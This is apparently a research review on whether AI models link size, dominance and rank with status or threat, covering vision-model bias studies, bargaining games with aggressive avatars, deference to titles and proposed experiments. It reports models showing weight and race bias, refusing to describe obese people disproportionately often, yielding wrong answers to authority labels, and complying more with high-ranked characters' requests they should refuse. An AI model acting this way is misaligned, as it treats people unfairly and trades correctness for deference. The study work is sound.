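Faces on a plain background leave out most of what people use to judge who is in charge, such as posture, surroundings and other people's behavior. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and Nummenmaa (2024) used scenes from films, mostly Hollywood ones. They asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to rate 468 stills and 234 short clips on 138 social features from 0 to 100, and compared its ratings with those of 2,254 people. GPT-4V could not process video at the time, so it received two or four frames and a speech transcript for each clip.

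For the stills, GPT-4V's ratings had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the human average across all the features. A single person's ratings correlated with the average of the other people's at 0.56, so the model did slightly better than a typical participant. However, the researchers averaged five rounds of the model's answers, which gave it an advantage. For the clips, the correlations were 0.53 for GPT-4V and 0.62 for a single person.

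The features also grouped in similar ways in the human and GPT-4V ratings. In the human ratings, the dimension that explained the most variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant, and the next ran from empathetic to dominant. These are close to the valence and dominance dimensions that Oosterhof and Todorov found in ratings of faces. GPT-4V's dimensions matched the human ones best for the first three or four. The model seems to organise people in a scene partly by how dominant they are, much as human viewers do.

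A brain-imaging test gave a striking result for one feature. The researchers had scans of 97 people watching film clips, and looked for places in the brain that were more active when a feature was more prominent on screen. They did this once with human ratings of the clips and once with GPT-4V's. For "authoritarian", 99% of the places that GPT-4V's ratings picked out also appeared with the human ratings, against an average of 73% across features. GPT-4V must have recognised authoritarian behaviour in much the same clips as people did. (The brains in the study were all human, so the result says nothing about whether the model reacts to such behaviour.)

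GPT-4V was much worse at judging submissiveness. Its ratings of how submissive people looked in the film stills correlated with the human average at less than 0.25. People found this hard too, and a single person's ratings correlated with the rest of the group's at between 0.35 and 0.40. The infants in Thomsen's experiments had an easier task because they saw the whole conflict, while a film still shows only one moment, before anyone has given way.

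The model also did badly on "harassing someone" in the clips. Santavirta and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's content filters interfered. If so, a model's answers about threatening people may partly reflect what its developer allows it to write, and a low threat rating would be poor evidence that the model doesn't link size and dominance with threat.

### Heavier bodies

These studies of faces and scenes did not isolate the effect of a person's body. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It used 171,000 computer-generated pictures of people at work, arranged in sets that varied the person's race, gender or physical characteristics but kept the job and scene nearly the same. One set might show a skinny and an obese version of the same doctor. Five open models and GPT-4o produced more than 57 million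 responses to the pictures.

Models don't seem to treat a larger body simply as a sign of importance. When the researchers asked the models to rate each person's job performance from 1 to 10, obese people got lower ratings than skinny people of the same gender. The models also tended to rate obese people as less competent and less warm, and as making a worse first impression in an interview. For most other groups, the researchers found no meaningful differences in the ratings.

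The models' free descriptions followed the same pattern. The researchers identified the picture in each set that drew the most offensive text. Among the most extreme cases where body type or age and gender varied, that picture showed an obese person 60–80% of the time. GPT-4o wrote less offensive text than the open models, but it refused to describe obese people 4–6% of the time, about five times its refusal rate for other groups. Howard and colleagues suggest that a filter may have blocked offensive answers. A door system that did this would be unable to log some visitors because of their weight, so it would treat them differently even if it never insulted anyone.

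This looks much more like the stigma of obesity than like fear of a formidable man. A formidable man seems more able than others, but the models associated obese workers with lower ability. Some of the models' vocabulary does hint at something closer to threat. The researchers listed words that each model used unusually often for a particular group and that GPT-4o had flagged as stereotypes. For obese Latino people, the open model BakLLaVA's list includes "dominant", "bossy" and "aggressive", as well as "lazy" and "unprofessional".

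The lists for Black men are closer to the human research on size. GPT-4o's list includes "muscular", "trouble" and "gang-related", and another model's includes "bouncer". These words combine physical strength and danger, as did the misjudgments that Wilson and colleagues found in people. However, the lists contain only unusually frequent words, and most of the models' descriptions were neutral about race. The pictures may also be partly responsible, because an image generator that had learned the same stereotype could have drawn the Black men with bigger muscles. In that case, GPT-4o was describing what the pictures showed.

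### Who looks safe and who looks rich

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, dealt with that problem by editing real photographs. They started with 48 pictures of people in six jobs, from cooks to chief executives, and used an image editor to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five racial groups and two genders. Only the face changed, apart from small adjustments to hair or accessories, so the body, clothes, pose and background stayed the same.

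Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose one. One question was who appeared to earn more. Another, which the researchers call perceived safety, was whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Each question covered 2,160 pairs. The models saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers kept a comparison only if the model chose the same version both times. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

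Models tended to choose the man's face as the higher earner and the woman's face as the safer person to approach. Changing the face from a woman's to a man's therefore made the person seem both more important and more threatening, and the imposing visitor at the office door might be judged the same way. Racial patterns were clearest on the income question, where models often preferred White men and often rejected Black women. The order of the racial groups varied more on the safety question.

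The results show the direction of the models' preferences better than their strength, because the models had to choose. A model that judged two faces almost equally safe would still have to name one, and a slight but consistent leaning would produce the same answer every time.

The safety question also requires the model to predict whom a user would feel comfortable approaching. A model that answers "the woman" may be predicting human caution correctly. It hasn't described the man as dangerous or treated him differently. The income question has a similar problem, because it is about who appears to earn more. Men do earn more on average, so the answer could reflect that statistic, a common impression or both.

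Small changes in wording can change the kind of answer a question calls for. "Which of these men would most people find more threatening?" is about people's opinions, "Which of these men is more likely to cause trouble tonight?" calls for the model's own verdict, and "Should I let him in?" calls for something close to an action. The job-performance ratings in the study by Howard and colleagues are closer to a verdict than answers to the safety question are, so the low scores for obese workers are more worrying than a correct forecast of other people's prejudice would be.

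### Height and muscle

None of these experiments changed a person's height or muscles while keeping everything else the same. The human tendency is mainly about tall, strong-looking bodies, but the closest evidence from models concerns faces, gender and body fat, which are all poor substitutes.

A dominant face is at best a rough guide to a person's size and strength. In the research that Wilson and colleagues cite, people's estimates of strength from the face alone account for only about a fifth of the variation in measured strength. A man with a heavy jaw can also be short, so a model that treats heavy-jawed men as dangerous might still ignore height entirely.

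Swapping a man's face for a woman's changes far more than apparent strength. People expect men and women to differ in behavior, earnings and crime, and a model will have learned these expectations too. Chen and colleagues kept the body fixed, so they never compared a larger body with a smaller one.

Obesity makes a body larger but carries its own stigma. A model might rate obese workers lower and tall, muscular ones higher, and an average over "large people" would hide both effects. The results on obesity still count against the idea that models associate any increase in size with higher status.

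A direct test would not be difficult to build. Researchers could give a model two descriptions of a visitor without a badge, identical except that one says "5 feet 5" and the other "6 feet 4". They could also show it pictures of the same man in the same doorway, changing only his height in one set and only his build in another. The door frame gives a reference for his height, since a low camera can otherwise make a short man look tall. Given what Hausladen and colleagues found about smiles and lighting, both would have to stay fixed. Repeating the test with women would show whether the model, like people, links strength with status less strongly for women than for men.

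The model would then need to answer several questions about each visitor, such as how threatening most people would find him, how much of a risk he really is, whether he is more likely to be a director or a junior clerk, and whether to open the door. If height changed only the first answer, the model would be predicting the human tendency to link height with threat without showing it in its own judgments.

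## Does an opponent's intimidating appearance change what a model does?

In the most direct test so far, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024, *Kiss up, Kick down*) had two AI models bargain with an opponent over how to divide $100 while looking at pictures of fantasy characters. One model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, demanded less from opponents that looked more aggressive. But the researchers had told the models to act like the characters in the pictures, which makes the result hard to interpret. Newer models have since replaced both, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them.

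### Goblins and knights

The team generated 5,185 full-body pictures of invented characters, such as goblins and armoured knights. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku (a small Anthropic model) and ten graduate students rated how aggressive each one looked on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average student rating at 0.87 and Haiku's at 0.84, although Haiku's ratings were higher overall, averaging 5.17 against the students' 3.92.

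The researchers also labelled six visible features of each character, but not height or build. Weapons, bared teeth, covered faces and black clothes made characters look more aggressive to the students and both models, while smiles and white clothes made them look less so. Teeth mattered most to GPT-4o, adding 2.1 points to its rating, compared with 1.5 for the students.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Responders often reject unfair offers, as *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) puts the usual human offer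 at 40–50% of the total, far more than such a responder would require.

Sun and colleagues took the idea for their AI experiment from a 2007 study of people by Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson. People with taller avatars, the bodies that represented them in a virtual world, proposed less fair splits than people with shorter ones and were less willing to accept unfair offers. *What is Beyond Presence?* (2025) describes the way an avatar's look can change its user's behavior as the Proteus effect.

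In the first part of the AI version, each model played four rounds with each avatar against a scripted opponent, alternating between proposer and responder. The opponent accepted every proposal. When proposing, it first offered an even split and later offered the model only $25. Both models demanded about $63 on average. GPT-4o demanded $0.86 more for each extra point of aggressiveness in its own avatar, and Haiku demanded $1.66 more, which matches the human pattern.

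Models with more aggressive avatars were more likely to accept the $25 offer, the opposite of what Yee and Bailenson's work would predict. For GPT-4o, each additional point of aggressiveness raised the odds of accepting by about 44%. For Haiku, the increase was about 12%, and the avatar's aggressiveness explained almost none of the variation. Sun and colleagues suggest that a character who makes unfair offers may also accept them. Models with smiling avatars also accepted more often, although those avatars looked less aggressive, perhaps because the models took a smile as a sign of an agreeable personality.

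### Facing a fiercer opponent

The researchers then had two copies of the same model play each other. Each copy saw its own avatar and its opponent's. With five avatars at each of the seven levels of aggressiveness, there were 1,225 pairings.

GPT-4o demanded $1.617 more for each additional point of aggressiveness in its own avatar and $0.614 less for each additional point in its opponent's. The table shows its average demands at the extremes of aggressiveness.

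| GPT-4o's own avatar | Mildest opponent | Most aggressive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | $57.11 | $51.77 |
| Most aggressive | $68.90 | $63.77 |

GPT-4o demanded a little over $5 less from a fierce opponent, but its own avatar changed its demand by more than twice as much. Even the mildest characters lowered their demands only to slightly more than half the money when facing the fiercest opponents. This is close to an even split, which is a normal offer between people.

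The opponent's appearance had no detectable overall effect on Haiku's demands (a change of $0.03 per point, which could easily be chance). After an opponent rejected Haiku's offer, Haiku's next demand fell by $0.17 for each point of the opponent's aggressiveness, but the two avatars together explained only about 2% of the variation in those demands.

Sun and colleagues also recorded the lowest offer each player accepted. For GPT-4o, this fell by $0.96 for each point of the opponent's aggressiveness and rose by $0.74 for each point of its own avatar's. For Haiku, it fell by $0.35 and $0.26 respectively, so Haiku, unlike people, again settled for less when its own avatar looked more aggressive. This measure is flawed because aggressive characters made lower offers, and a player who gets low offers all game can accept only low ones, even if the opponent's looks don't affect its decisions. Sun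 and colleagues raise this problem for Haiku, but it applies to GPT-4o as well.

### Looks, conduct and role-play

The fierce-looking opponents in these games also behaved fiercely, because each copy of the model was playing its own character. The paper prints part of a game between a goblin with an aggressiveness of 1 and a black knight with a 7. The goblin, which addressed the knight as "big guy", opened by asking for $60. The knight accepted but warned that it would be watching, then demanded $70 for itself. The goblin agreed, and in the next round it asked for only $50. By then it could have been reacting to the knight's threat and greedy demand as well as to its picture.

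The $0.614 figure averages demands from all rounds, so it mixes reactions to the opponent's appearance with reactions to its behavior. Analyzing only the opening proposals would separate them.

A bigger problem is that the instructions told each model "You are the character in the following image" and asked it to consider that character's traits. GPT-4o wasn't told to go easy on frightening opponents, but when it played a goblin, it may have given ground to a black knight because that suited the character. Written descriptions can also change how a model bargains. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) used them to give copies of GPT-4-turbo different personalities, then had the copies divide $100. In games that ended in a deal, disagreeable negotiators got $67 of the $100 against agreeable ones when they moved first and $59 when they moved second.

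GPT-4o could also have made a reasonable inference about how its opponent would respond. Suppose a proposer is choosing between keeping $60 and keeping $50, and is sure that anyone would accept an even split. If it thinks a mild opponent has a 90% chance of accepting $40, asking for $60 is worth $54 on average, so it should ask for $60. If it thinks a fierce opponent has only a 75% chance of accepting $40, the same demand is worth $45, and it should ask for $50. The proposer gives way purely to make more money. (GPT-4o would have been wrong to expect this of other copies of itself, at least going by the scripted games, where its aggressive characters accepted bad offers more often.)

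The explanation closest to the human tendency is that the model follows a heuristic of conceding to anyone who looks fierce, even when their looks have no bearing on what they will do. All three explanations predict that GPT-4o demands less from the black knight, so the experiment doesn't show which is right. It also provides little evidence about size. A large character may have looked more aggressive to the models, but a small one with a knife and visible teeth did too.

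### Later tests with other cues

More recent experiments have better controls but use different cues. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents. One set described people who use AI as mostly helping others, and another described them as mostly exploiting others. Two control sets described users pursuing legitimate personal goals or just getting tasks done. Copies trained on the first two sets then played a trust game. A model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player, the amount sent triples, and the other player may return some.

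The researchers asked for the model's forecast separately from its choice. When the other player was an AI user with a record of ten generous exchanges, models trained on the prosocial documents and models trained on the antisocial ones both expected about $15 back if they sent everything. Yet the first group sent about $8.60 and the second sent $3.70. Similarly, the calm and alarmed agents in the street example made the same forecast but acted differently.

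Kumar and colleagues also replaced the other player's decision with a random device that had the same record. After ten exploitative exchanges, the antisocial models sent 8 cents when a person decided and $7.19 when the device did. The study did not vary anyone's appearance, but this kind of control would show whether a model's caution depends on the person or only on the expected returns.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) includes height, but only as a trait that ought not to matter. Current OpenAI and Anthropic models had to decide how far to trust another participant's report about the colour of a chip. The models were generally more likely to disregard a participant described as tall, left-handed or late than one with no description. Almost any description had a similar effect, so someone who compared only "a tall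 participant" with "a participant" could have mistaken the result for distrust of tall people.

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to assign police priorities to pairs of emergency calls that differed only in a person's religious dress or name, race, or gender. These details changed the priority when the seriousness of the incident was unclear, but their effect mostly disappeared when it was obvious. If an opponent's size works the same way, it should matter most when a model knows little else about them, as with a stranger who has forgotten his badge. The results don't show whether the models used a heuristic, because a careful reasoner would also rely more on weak evidence when it had nothing better.

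Tests designed for robots come closer to physical action. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, had language models choose how far a robot should stand from a person, whom it should help first and how great a security risk someone posed. The models judged people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), GPT models directing an office robot consistently sent it to the same one of two human-resources workers. The paper attributes this to her age, gender and cultural background making her seem more experienced. Neither study varied height or build. The robot tasks in *RoboView-Bias* (2025) don't either, since they isolate the effects of object colour and camera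 angle. *FairLens* (2026) asks whether a pictured person looks like a threat, but doesn't ask the model to choose an action.

### A clean test of physical size

A better experiment would keep the ultimatum game and remove the fantasy. The model would play one round as itself, by text, against a stranger in another building whom it would never deal with again. The stranger's strength therefore couldn't affect the outcome.

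The model would see the stranger in one of the doorway pictures proposed in the previous section, which differ only in the person's height or only in their build. Researchers could make these pictures by editing real photographs of many men and women. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested the effect of attractiveness in a similar way, by showing models the same faces with and without a beauty filter.

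Researchers would need to check the edits. Chen and colleagues confirmed that 97.9% of their edited faces showed the intended race and gender, and human raters could similarly confirm that the person looked taller but no angrier. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that models can overlook changes to a picture, so the researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which version is taller. A correct answer about danger doesn't prove that a model is looking at the person. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) found that models which rated the danger in a robot's view correctly were no better at locating the person in it.

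A text version is easier to run but harder to control. Changing "short" to "tall" also changes whatever else the model associates with those words. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes this problem for such edits in general. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that models tend to rebuild the whole scenario around a changed detail, so a tall stranger might also become a richer one. Some games should therefore change an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the stranger's shirt, to show how much demands change after any edit.

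The researchers would record three things:

- how much the model demands as proposer
- the lowest offer it would accept as responder, stated before it sees an offer, which avoids the flaw in Sun and colleagues' measure
- its forecast, in a separate conversation, of the chance that this stranger would accept $40

They should also count refusals to play, since a model that refuses to bargain with large men is treating them differently.

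In a further condition, the stranger's size would carry no information, because the researchers would tell the model that they had changed the stranger's height at random and that the stranger's replies came from a list written in advance. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends telling the model about the setup in this way, because it stops the model from guessing why a detail is there.

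Telling the model to ignore size would be risky. When Arnold and colleagues told one OpenAI model to treat descriptions as irrelevant, it disregarded between 63% and 93% of the participants in every group, including those with no description. A statement about where the replies come from might also change how the model plays, so it should appear in games with both tall and short strangers. Any remaining difference between them would then be due to height.

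The three explanations make different predictions about whether a model will demand less from the larger stranger:

| Condition | Role-play | Reasonable inference | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays a timid character | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model plays as itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model plays as itself and size carries no information | No | No | Yes |

The forecasts provide a second check. If a model predicts that both strangers are equally likely to accept $40 but still demands less from the larger one, inference can't explain the difference. If Marks and colleagues are right, a model with no assigned character is still playing one, the Assistant. But an inherited bias would show up in practice as concessions by the Assistant.

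The effect could be small, so the test would need many games. GPT-4o's average demands in the scripted games had a standard deviation of $2.84 across avatars. If single games varied by the same amount, researchers would need about 130 games at each height for an 80% chance of detecting a $1 difference, and more if single games varied more.

A robot version could measure how much room a robot leaves when it passes somebody in a corridor. The researchers should measure the gap from the edge of the person's body. If they measured it from the centre, a robot that left everyone the same gap would seem to keep farther away from broad people.

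## Do models defer to agents with higher rank?

Language models often defer to agents with senior titles, but how much they defer depends heavily on how the prompt describes the rank. Rank stated in words is the closest thing to physical imposingness that researchers have studied in any depth. Most of their experiments measure deference, which means moving an answer or demand closer to another agent's because of who that agent is.

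The design of one such experiment goes back to 1972, when the sociologist Joseph Berger and co-workers studied pairs of US Air Force personnel. Each person judged whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, which was so ambiguous that either answer was about equally likely. The partners sat apart, learned each other's choices and then chose again. People who believed their partner outranked them gave up their first choice more often, although military rank has no bearing on how well someone judges rectangles.

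*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted this for pairs of language models. Both models read the same film review and rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01. Each condition had about 500 pairs.

| First model and its label | Second model and its label | First deferred | Second deferred |
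|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-4.1 nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-4.1 nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, junior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When identical copies of a model were labeled "senior expert and team leader" and "junior trainee", the junior copy deferred 35 percentage points more than the senior copy. Compared with copies that had equal labels, the senior copy deferred 18 points less and the junior copy 15 points more.

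The gap depended on the prompt's wording, however. In a pilot, Barkett gave the models only credentials and descriptions of expertise, and the gap was 6 points, which could easily be chance. The large gap appeared after the prompt assigned explicit roles and stated whose judgment takes precedence. That is close to an instruction, and a model that follows instructions would defer even if seniority alone had no effect.

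Barkett concludes that capability outweighed rank in the mixed pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, deferred about as often whatever its label, and making it the senior partner produced no hierarchy. But the results would look the same if the labels had no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.1 nano had also seen only one number as evidence of its partner's ability, and it deferred to that weaker partner in 76% of trials when their labels were equal, which is odd if it had detected that it was the better judge.

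Mixed pairs may have deferred more simply because they disagreed more often. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same score, and a model that already agrees with its partner can't move toward it. This problem doesn't affect the 35-point gap, because both copies in a pair faced the same disagreements. That gap is the most reliable result in the study, though it comes from a small, outdated model.

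### Principals, judges and chief executives

People usually exert rank in conversation rather than through a single exchange of numbers, as with the film ratings. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) had two copies of a model play characters from fourteen pairs of roles, such as a principal and a teacher or a police captain and a lieutenant. One character tried to change the other's mind on a topic such as nuclear power. Another AI model judged whether the attempt succeeded, and agreed with human judges in 83% of the cases they checked.

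In all six models, persuasion worked more often when the persuader had the higher rank. The gap was about 6 percentage points in the three smaller models (25.0% to 30.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B) and between 1.6 and 3.7 points in the three larger ones (15.7% to 18.2% for GPT-5). Higher-ranked characters also succeeded 2.0 to 3.7 points more often when they asked for something the model should have refused.

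These differences are modest, and the listener's deference may not explain all of them. Swapping the ranks also changed the persuader's character, and a model playing a principal may argue more confidently than one playing a teacher. The GPT models, for instance, used "we" more and "I" less when playing high-ranking characters, as research finds human leaders tend to do. The effect also barely faded as the conversations went on, with the gap for Qwen shrinking only from 5.9 to 5.1 points between the fifth and fifteenth turns. If the models were using rank to make up for missing information, they would probably rely on it less after fifteen turns of argument, so role-play seems a better explanation.

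*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of rank may come more from the higher-ranked agent keeping its position than from the lower-ranked agent yielding. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. One was always labelled "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles, grouped by type of power: formal position (such as judge), personal respect (such as mentor) or expertise (such as specialist). The researchers measured how often the "General Public" agent's verdict matched the one the titled agent had reached after its first turn.

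With GPT-4o on one set of texts, agreement rose by only 2 or 3 points over the first four turns when the title conveyed formal position, and by 7 or 8 points when it conveyed respect or expertise. A follow-up experiment kept the words of each conversation fixed and changed only the second agent's label. When that agent was also labeled "General Public", its verdict matched the first agent's opening verdict 91% of the time. When it had a title, the verdicts matched 54–74% of the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that authoritative agents keep their positions while ordinary agents change theirs.

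The evidence for this is uneven. GPT-4o's titled agents often rated the two texts equally, and a tie counts as disagreement with anyone who has a preference. DeepSeek R1 rarely gave ties, and its results were weaker. When the second agent had a title, agreement fell from 94% to between 80% and 88% on one set of texts and stayed about the same on the other. Still, the conclusion fits Barkett's identical pairs, in which the senior label reduced deference slightly more than the junior label increased it.

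YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, found that a chief executive did not sway models more than a colleague's casual remark, which is evidence against a general tendency to follow rank. The study put twenty copies of a model in a group discussion about a policy, such as a return to the office. Prompts made sixteen of them privately oppose the policy. The policy's backing ranged over five levels, from a few people mentioning it casually to an order from the highest authority.

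Averaged over eight models, 80% to 88% of those opposed in private did not object in public, depending on the authority level. This rate was highest when the backing was weakest. Authority level had a statistically significant effect in the pooled data (p = 0.005), but the rate did not consistently rise or fall with authority, and the effect was not significant in six of the eight models when analyzed individually.

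This null result deserves weight because it includes recent models and the strongest level of authority comes with real power to punish. But rates above 80% leave little room for authority to raise them further. Each level also used different scenarios, so the study never compared a chief executive's order with a colleague's remark about the same policy. The opponents were also prompted to fit in. When YS removed that goal and the claim that others supported the policy, the rates for individual models still ranged from 52% to 92%, so watching other agents agree seems enough to produce much of the conformity.

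Rank can also count against the person who has it. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, on disputes between people of different occupations. In one, a professor and a student each said the other had struck first. One had a bruised face and a medical report, and the other claimed a broken foot without any documents. When the student held the report, the models tended to protect the student alone. When the professor held it, this tendency disappeared or reversed, and most responses protected both people equally. A fixed bonus for high rank can't explain this. A model may be considering who is vulnerable as well as who is credible, so any advantage an imposing agent gains from seeming credible could be cancelled by its seeming less vulnerable.

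### Experts, friends and verified sources

A title has a clearer effect when the other agent claims to know a fact. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions with the answer a person favoured. They varied only the person's title and the suggested answer. Without the line, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of the medical questions correctly. The table shows how the line affected its accuracy on those questions.

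| Who favoured the answer | Change when the answer was right | Change when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The physician's opinion moved the model strongly in either direction, while a student's seems mostly to have disrupted its answers. Mammen and colleagues also found that a physician's wrong answer made the model more confident in its own wrong answers. Most of the eleven models deferred more to higher titles, although some of the smaller ones showed no clear trend.

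In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared how much language models defer to human experts, friends, and other language models. They gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous opinion of up to nine others. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed nine experts to a wrong answer 36.5% of the time, and nine language models to the same answer 16.0% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as the language models, so being human doesn't by itself explain the experts' greater influence.

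In a second experiment, a person and a language model disagreed. The tested models rarely changed their original answers. When they did, they usually sided with the person if that person was an expert (81–95% of changes, depending on the type of question), but more often with the other language model if the person was a friend.

Models' deference can depend on group membership as well as expertise. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had twelve open models answer questions after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. The groups could be arbitrary, such as "Blue" and "Green". A credential had a larger effect. Models followed wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the peers were labelled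 "safety-aligned" and 6.2% when they were labelled as lacking that credential.

The "safety-aligned" label is little evidence of whether a peer can judge the length of a line, which was one of the tasks. Of the labels tested, "Blue" and "safety-aligned" are probably the most like an imposing build, because both can change a model's answer while giving it little information about who is right. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, most of the effects of group membership became too small to detect.

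The largest effects come from a label that doesn't name a person. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attributed wrong answers on trivia questions to "the verified source". Seven of eight models then switched to a wrong answer on 45% to 88% of the questions they had originally got right. In most models, a user who claimed to be a domain expert had less influence. Neither cue made the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, give more wrong answers.

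Most of the models gave the word "verified" a lot of weight, even though they couldn't check it. But developers train models to rely on search results and documents, so the models may have treated the note like a reliable reference book.

### When deference is sound

A model that defers more to a physician than to a first-year student may be reasoning well, because physicians know more medicine. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) points out that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can rationally give weight to an expert label, and that the right weight depends on how reliable such experts are on the task.

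Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and knows that it is right about 60% of the time on questions like this one. An expert who is right 80% of the time gives the opposite answer. If the two make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the expert is right:

odds = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4 × 0.667 = 2.67

The first bracket is the ratio of the expert's right answers to wrong ones. The second is the ratio of the model's wrong answers to right ones, since the expert can be right only if the model is wrong. Odds of 2.67 to 1 mean the expert has about a 73% chance of being right, so the model should switch to the expert's answer.

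If the expert's title changes to "trainee" but the accuracy stays at 80%, the calculation is the same and the model should still switch. A model that switches for the professor but not for the trainee is responding to the title itself. But a model with no information about accuracy has to estimate it, and the title is a sensible clue.

| Other agent | Accuracy | Chance that the other agent is right | Sound choice |
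|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 80%, known | 73% | Switch |
| Trainee | 80%, known | 73% | Switch |
| Professor | 80%, guessed from title | 73% | Switch |
| Trainee | 55%, guessed from title | 45% | Keep own answer |

The model's own ability matters just as much. If the model were right 90% of the time and the professor disagreed with it, the professor would have only a 31% chance of being right, so the model should keep its answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in nine real models. The more competent a model was on a question, the more reliable a source had to be before listening to it helped, and no rule based only on the source was best for any of the models. Always believing professors is therefore a poor rule, even if they are usually right.

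By this standard, most of the experiments on experts can't show a bias. Bajaj and Tiganj made their experts right exactly half the time, so the experts' answers carried no information overall. But each prompt stood alone, and nothing in it revealed this to the models. A model that took the label at face value would have had good reason to listen. Nine independent experts who are each right 80% of the time and all agree would outweigh the model's own answer even if it were 99% sure. The models followed nine wrong experts only 36.5% of the time on the reading questions, so they may have deferred too little for what they had been led to believe. (Real experts share textbooks and mistakes, which makes nine of them worth much less than nine independent ones.)

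Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models switch answers more often when they are uncertain. They asked seven models the same multiple-choice question many times and treated a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. Then they suggested a new, wrong option and recorded whether the model switched. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when it had been certain and 29.9% when it had not. On economics questions, the rates for Llama 3.3 70B were 7.0% and 77.2%.

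A model should yield more when it is unsure, according to the calculation. The researchers then attributed the suggestion to an authority, such as an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On the economics questions, this made GPT-5.4 yield more only where it had been unsure, which looks like inference. It made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B yield more even where they had been certain, which looks more like submission to the title. But that may not be submission, because a model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times, and it would then be right to defer to a panel of economists.

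### Same record, different title

The cleanest way to separate inference from bias is to tell the model how accurate each source is and then change only the source's title. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) did the first part. It gave a Gemma model and a Qwen model four-option multiple-choice questions, each with a prediction from a source whose accuracy the prompt stated. At 25% accuracy, the prediction is no better than a guess and should have no effect. At 0%, the predicted option is certainly wrong and the model should avoid it. Both models moved substantially toward the prediction in both cases. They also moved further toward a source with a stated accuracy of 1% than toward one with 5%.

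Titles can't explain that result. The models seem to have favored an answer because somebody had suggested it, and they gave too little weight to a number that should have made them reject it. A test of titles therefore needs to compare a titled source with an untitled one that has the same record. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake a general tendency to follow suggestions for deference to rank.

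A model can also misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and then fail to act on that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which gives fictional informants controlled accuracy records, credits earlier work on news outlets with drawing this distinction. The same distinction between judgment and action applies at the office door.

A full test could work as follows:

1. The model answers a yes-or-no question alone.
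2. It sees the opposite answer from a professor, a trainee or a person with no title.
3. The prompt states that person's record on 1,000 similar questions, either 80% or 50% correct.
4. The model gives a final answer.
5. In a separate conversation, it estimates the chance that this person is right.

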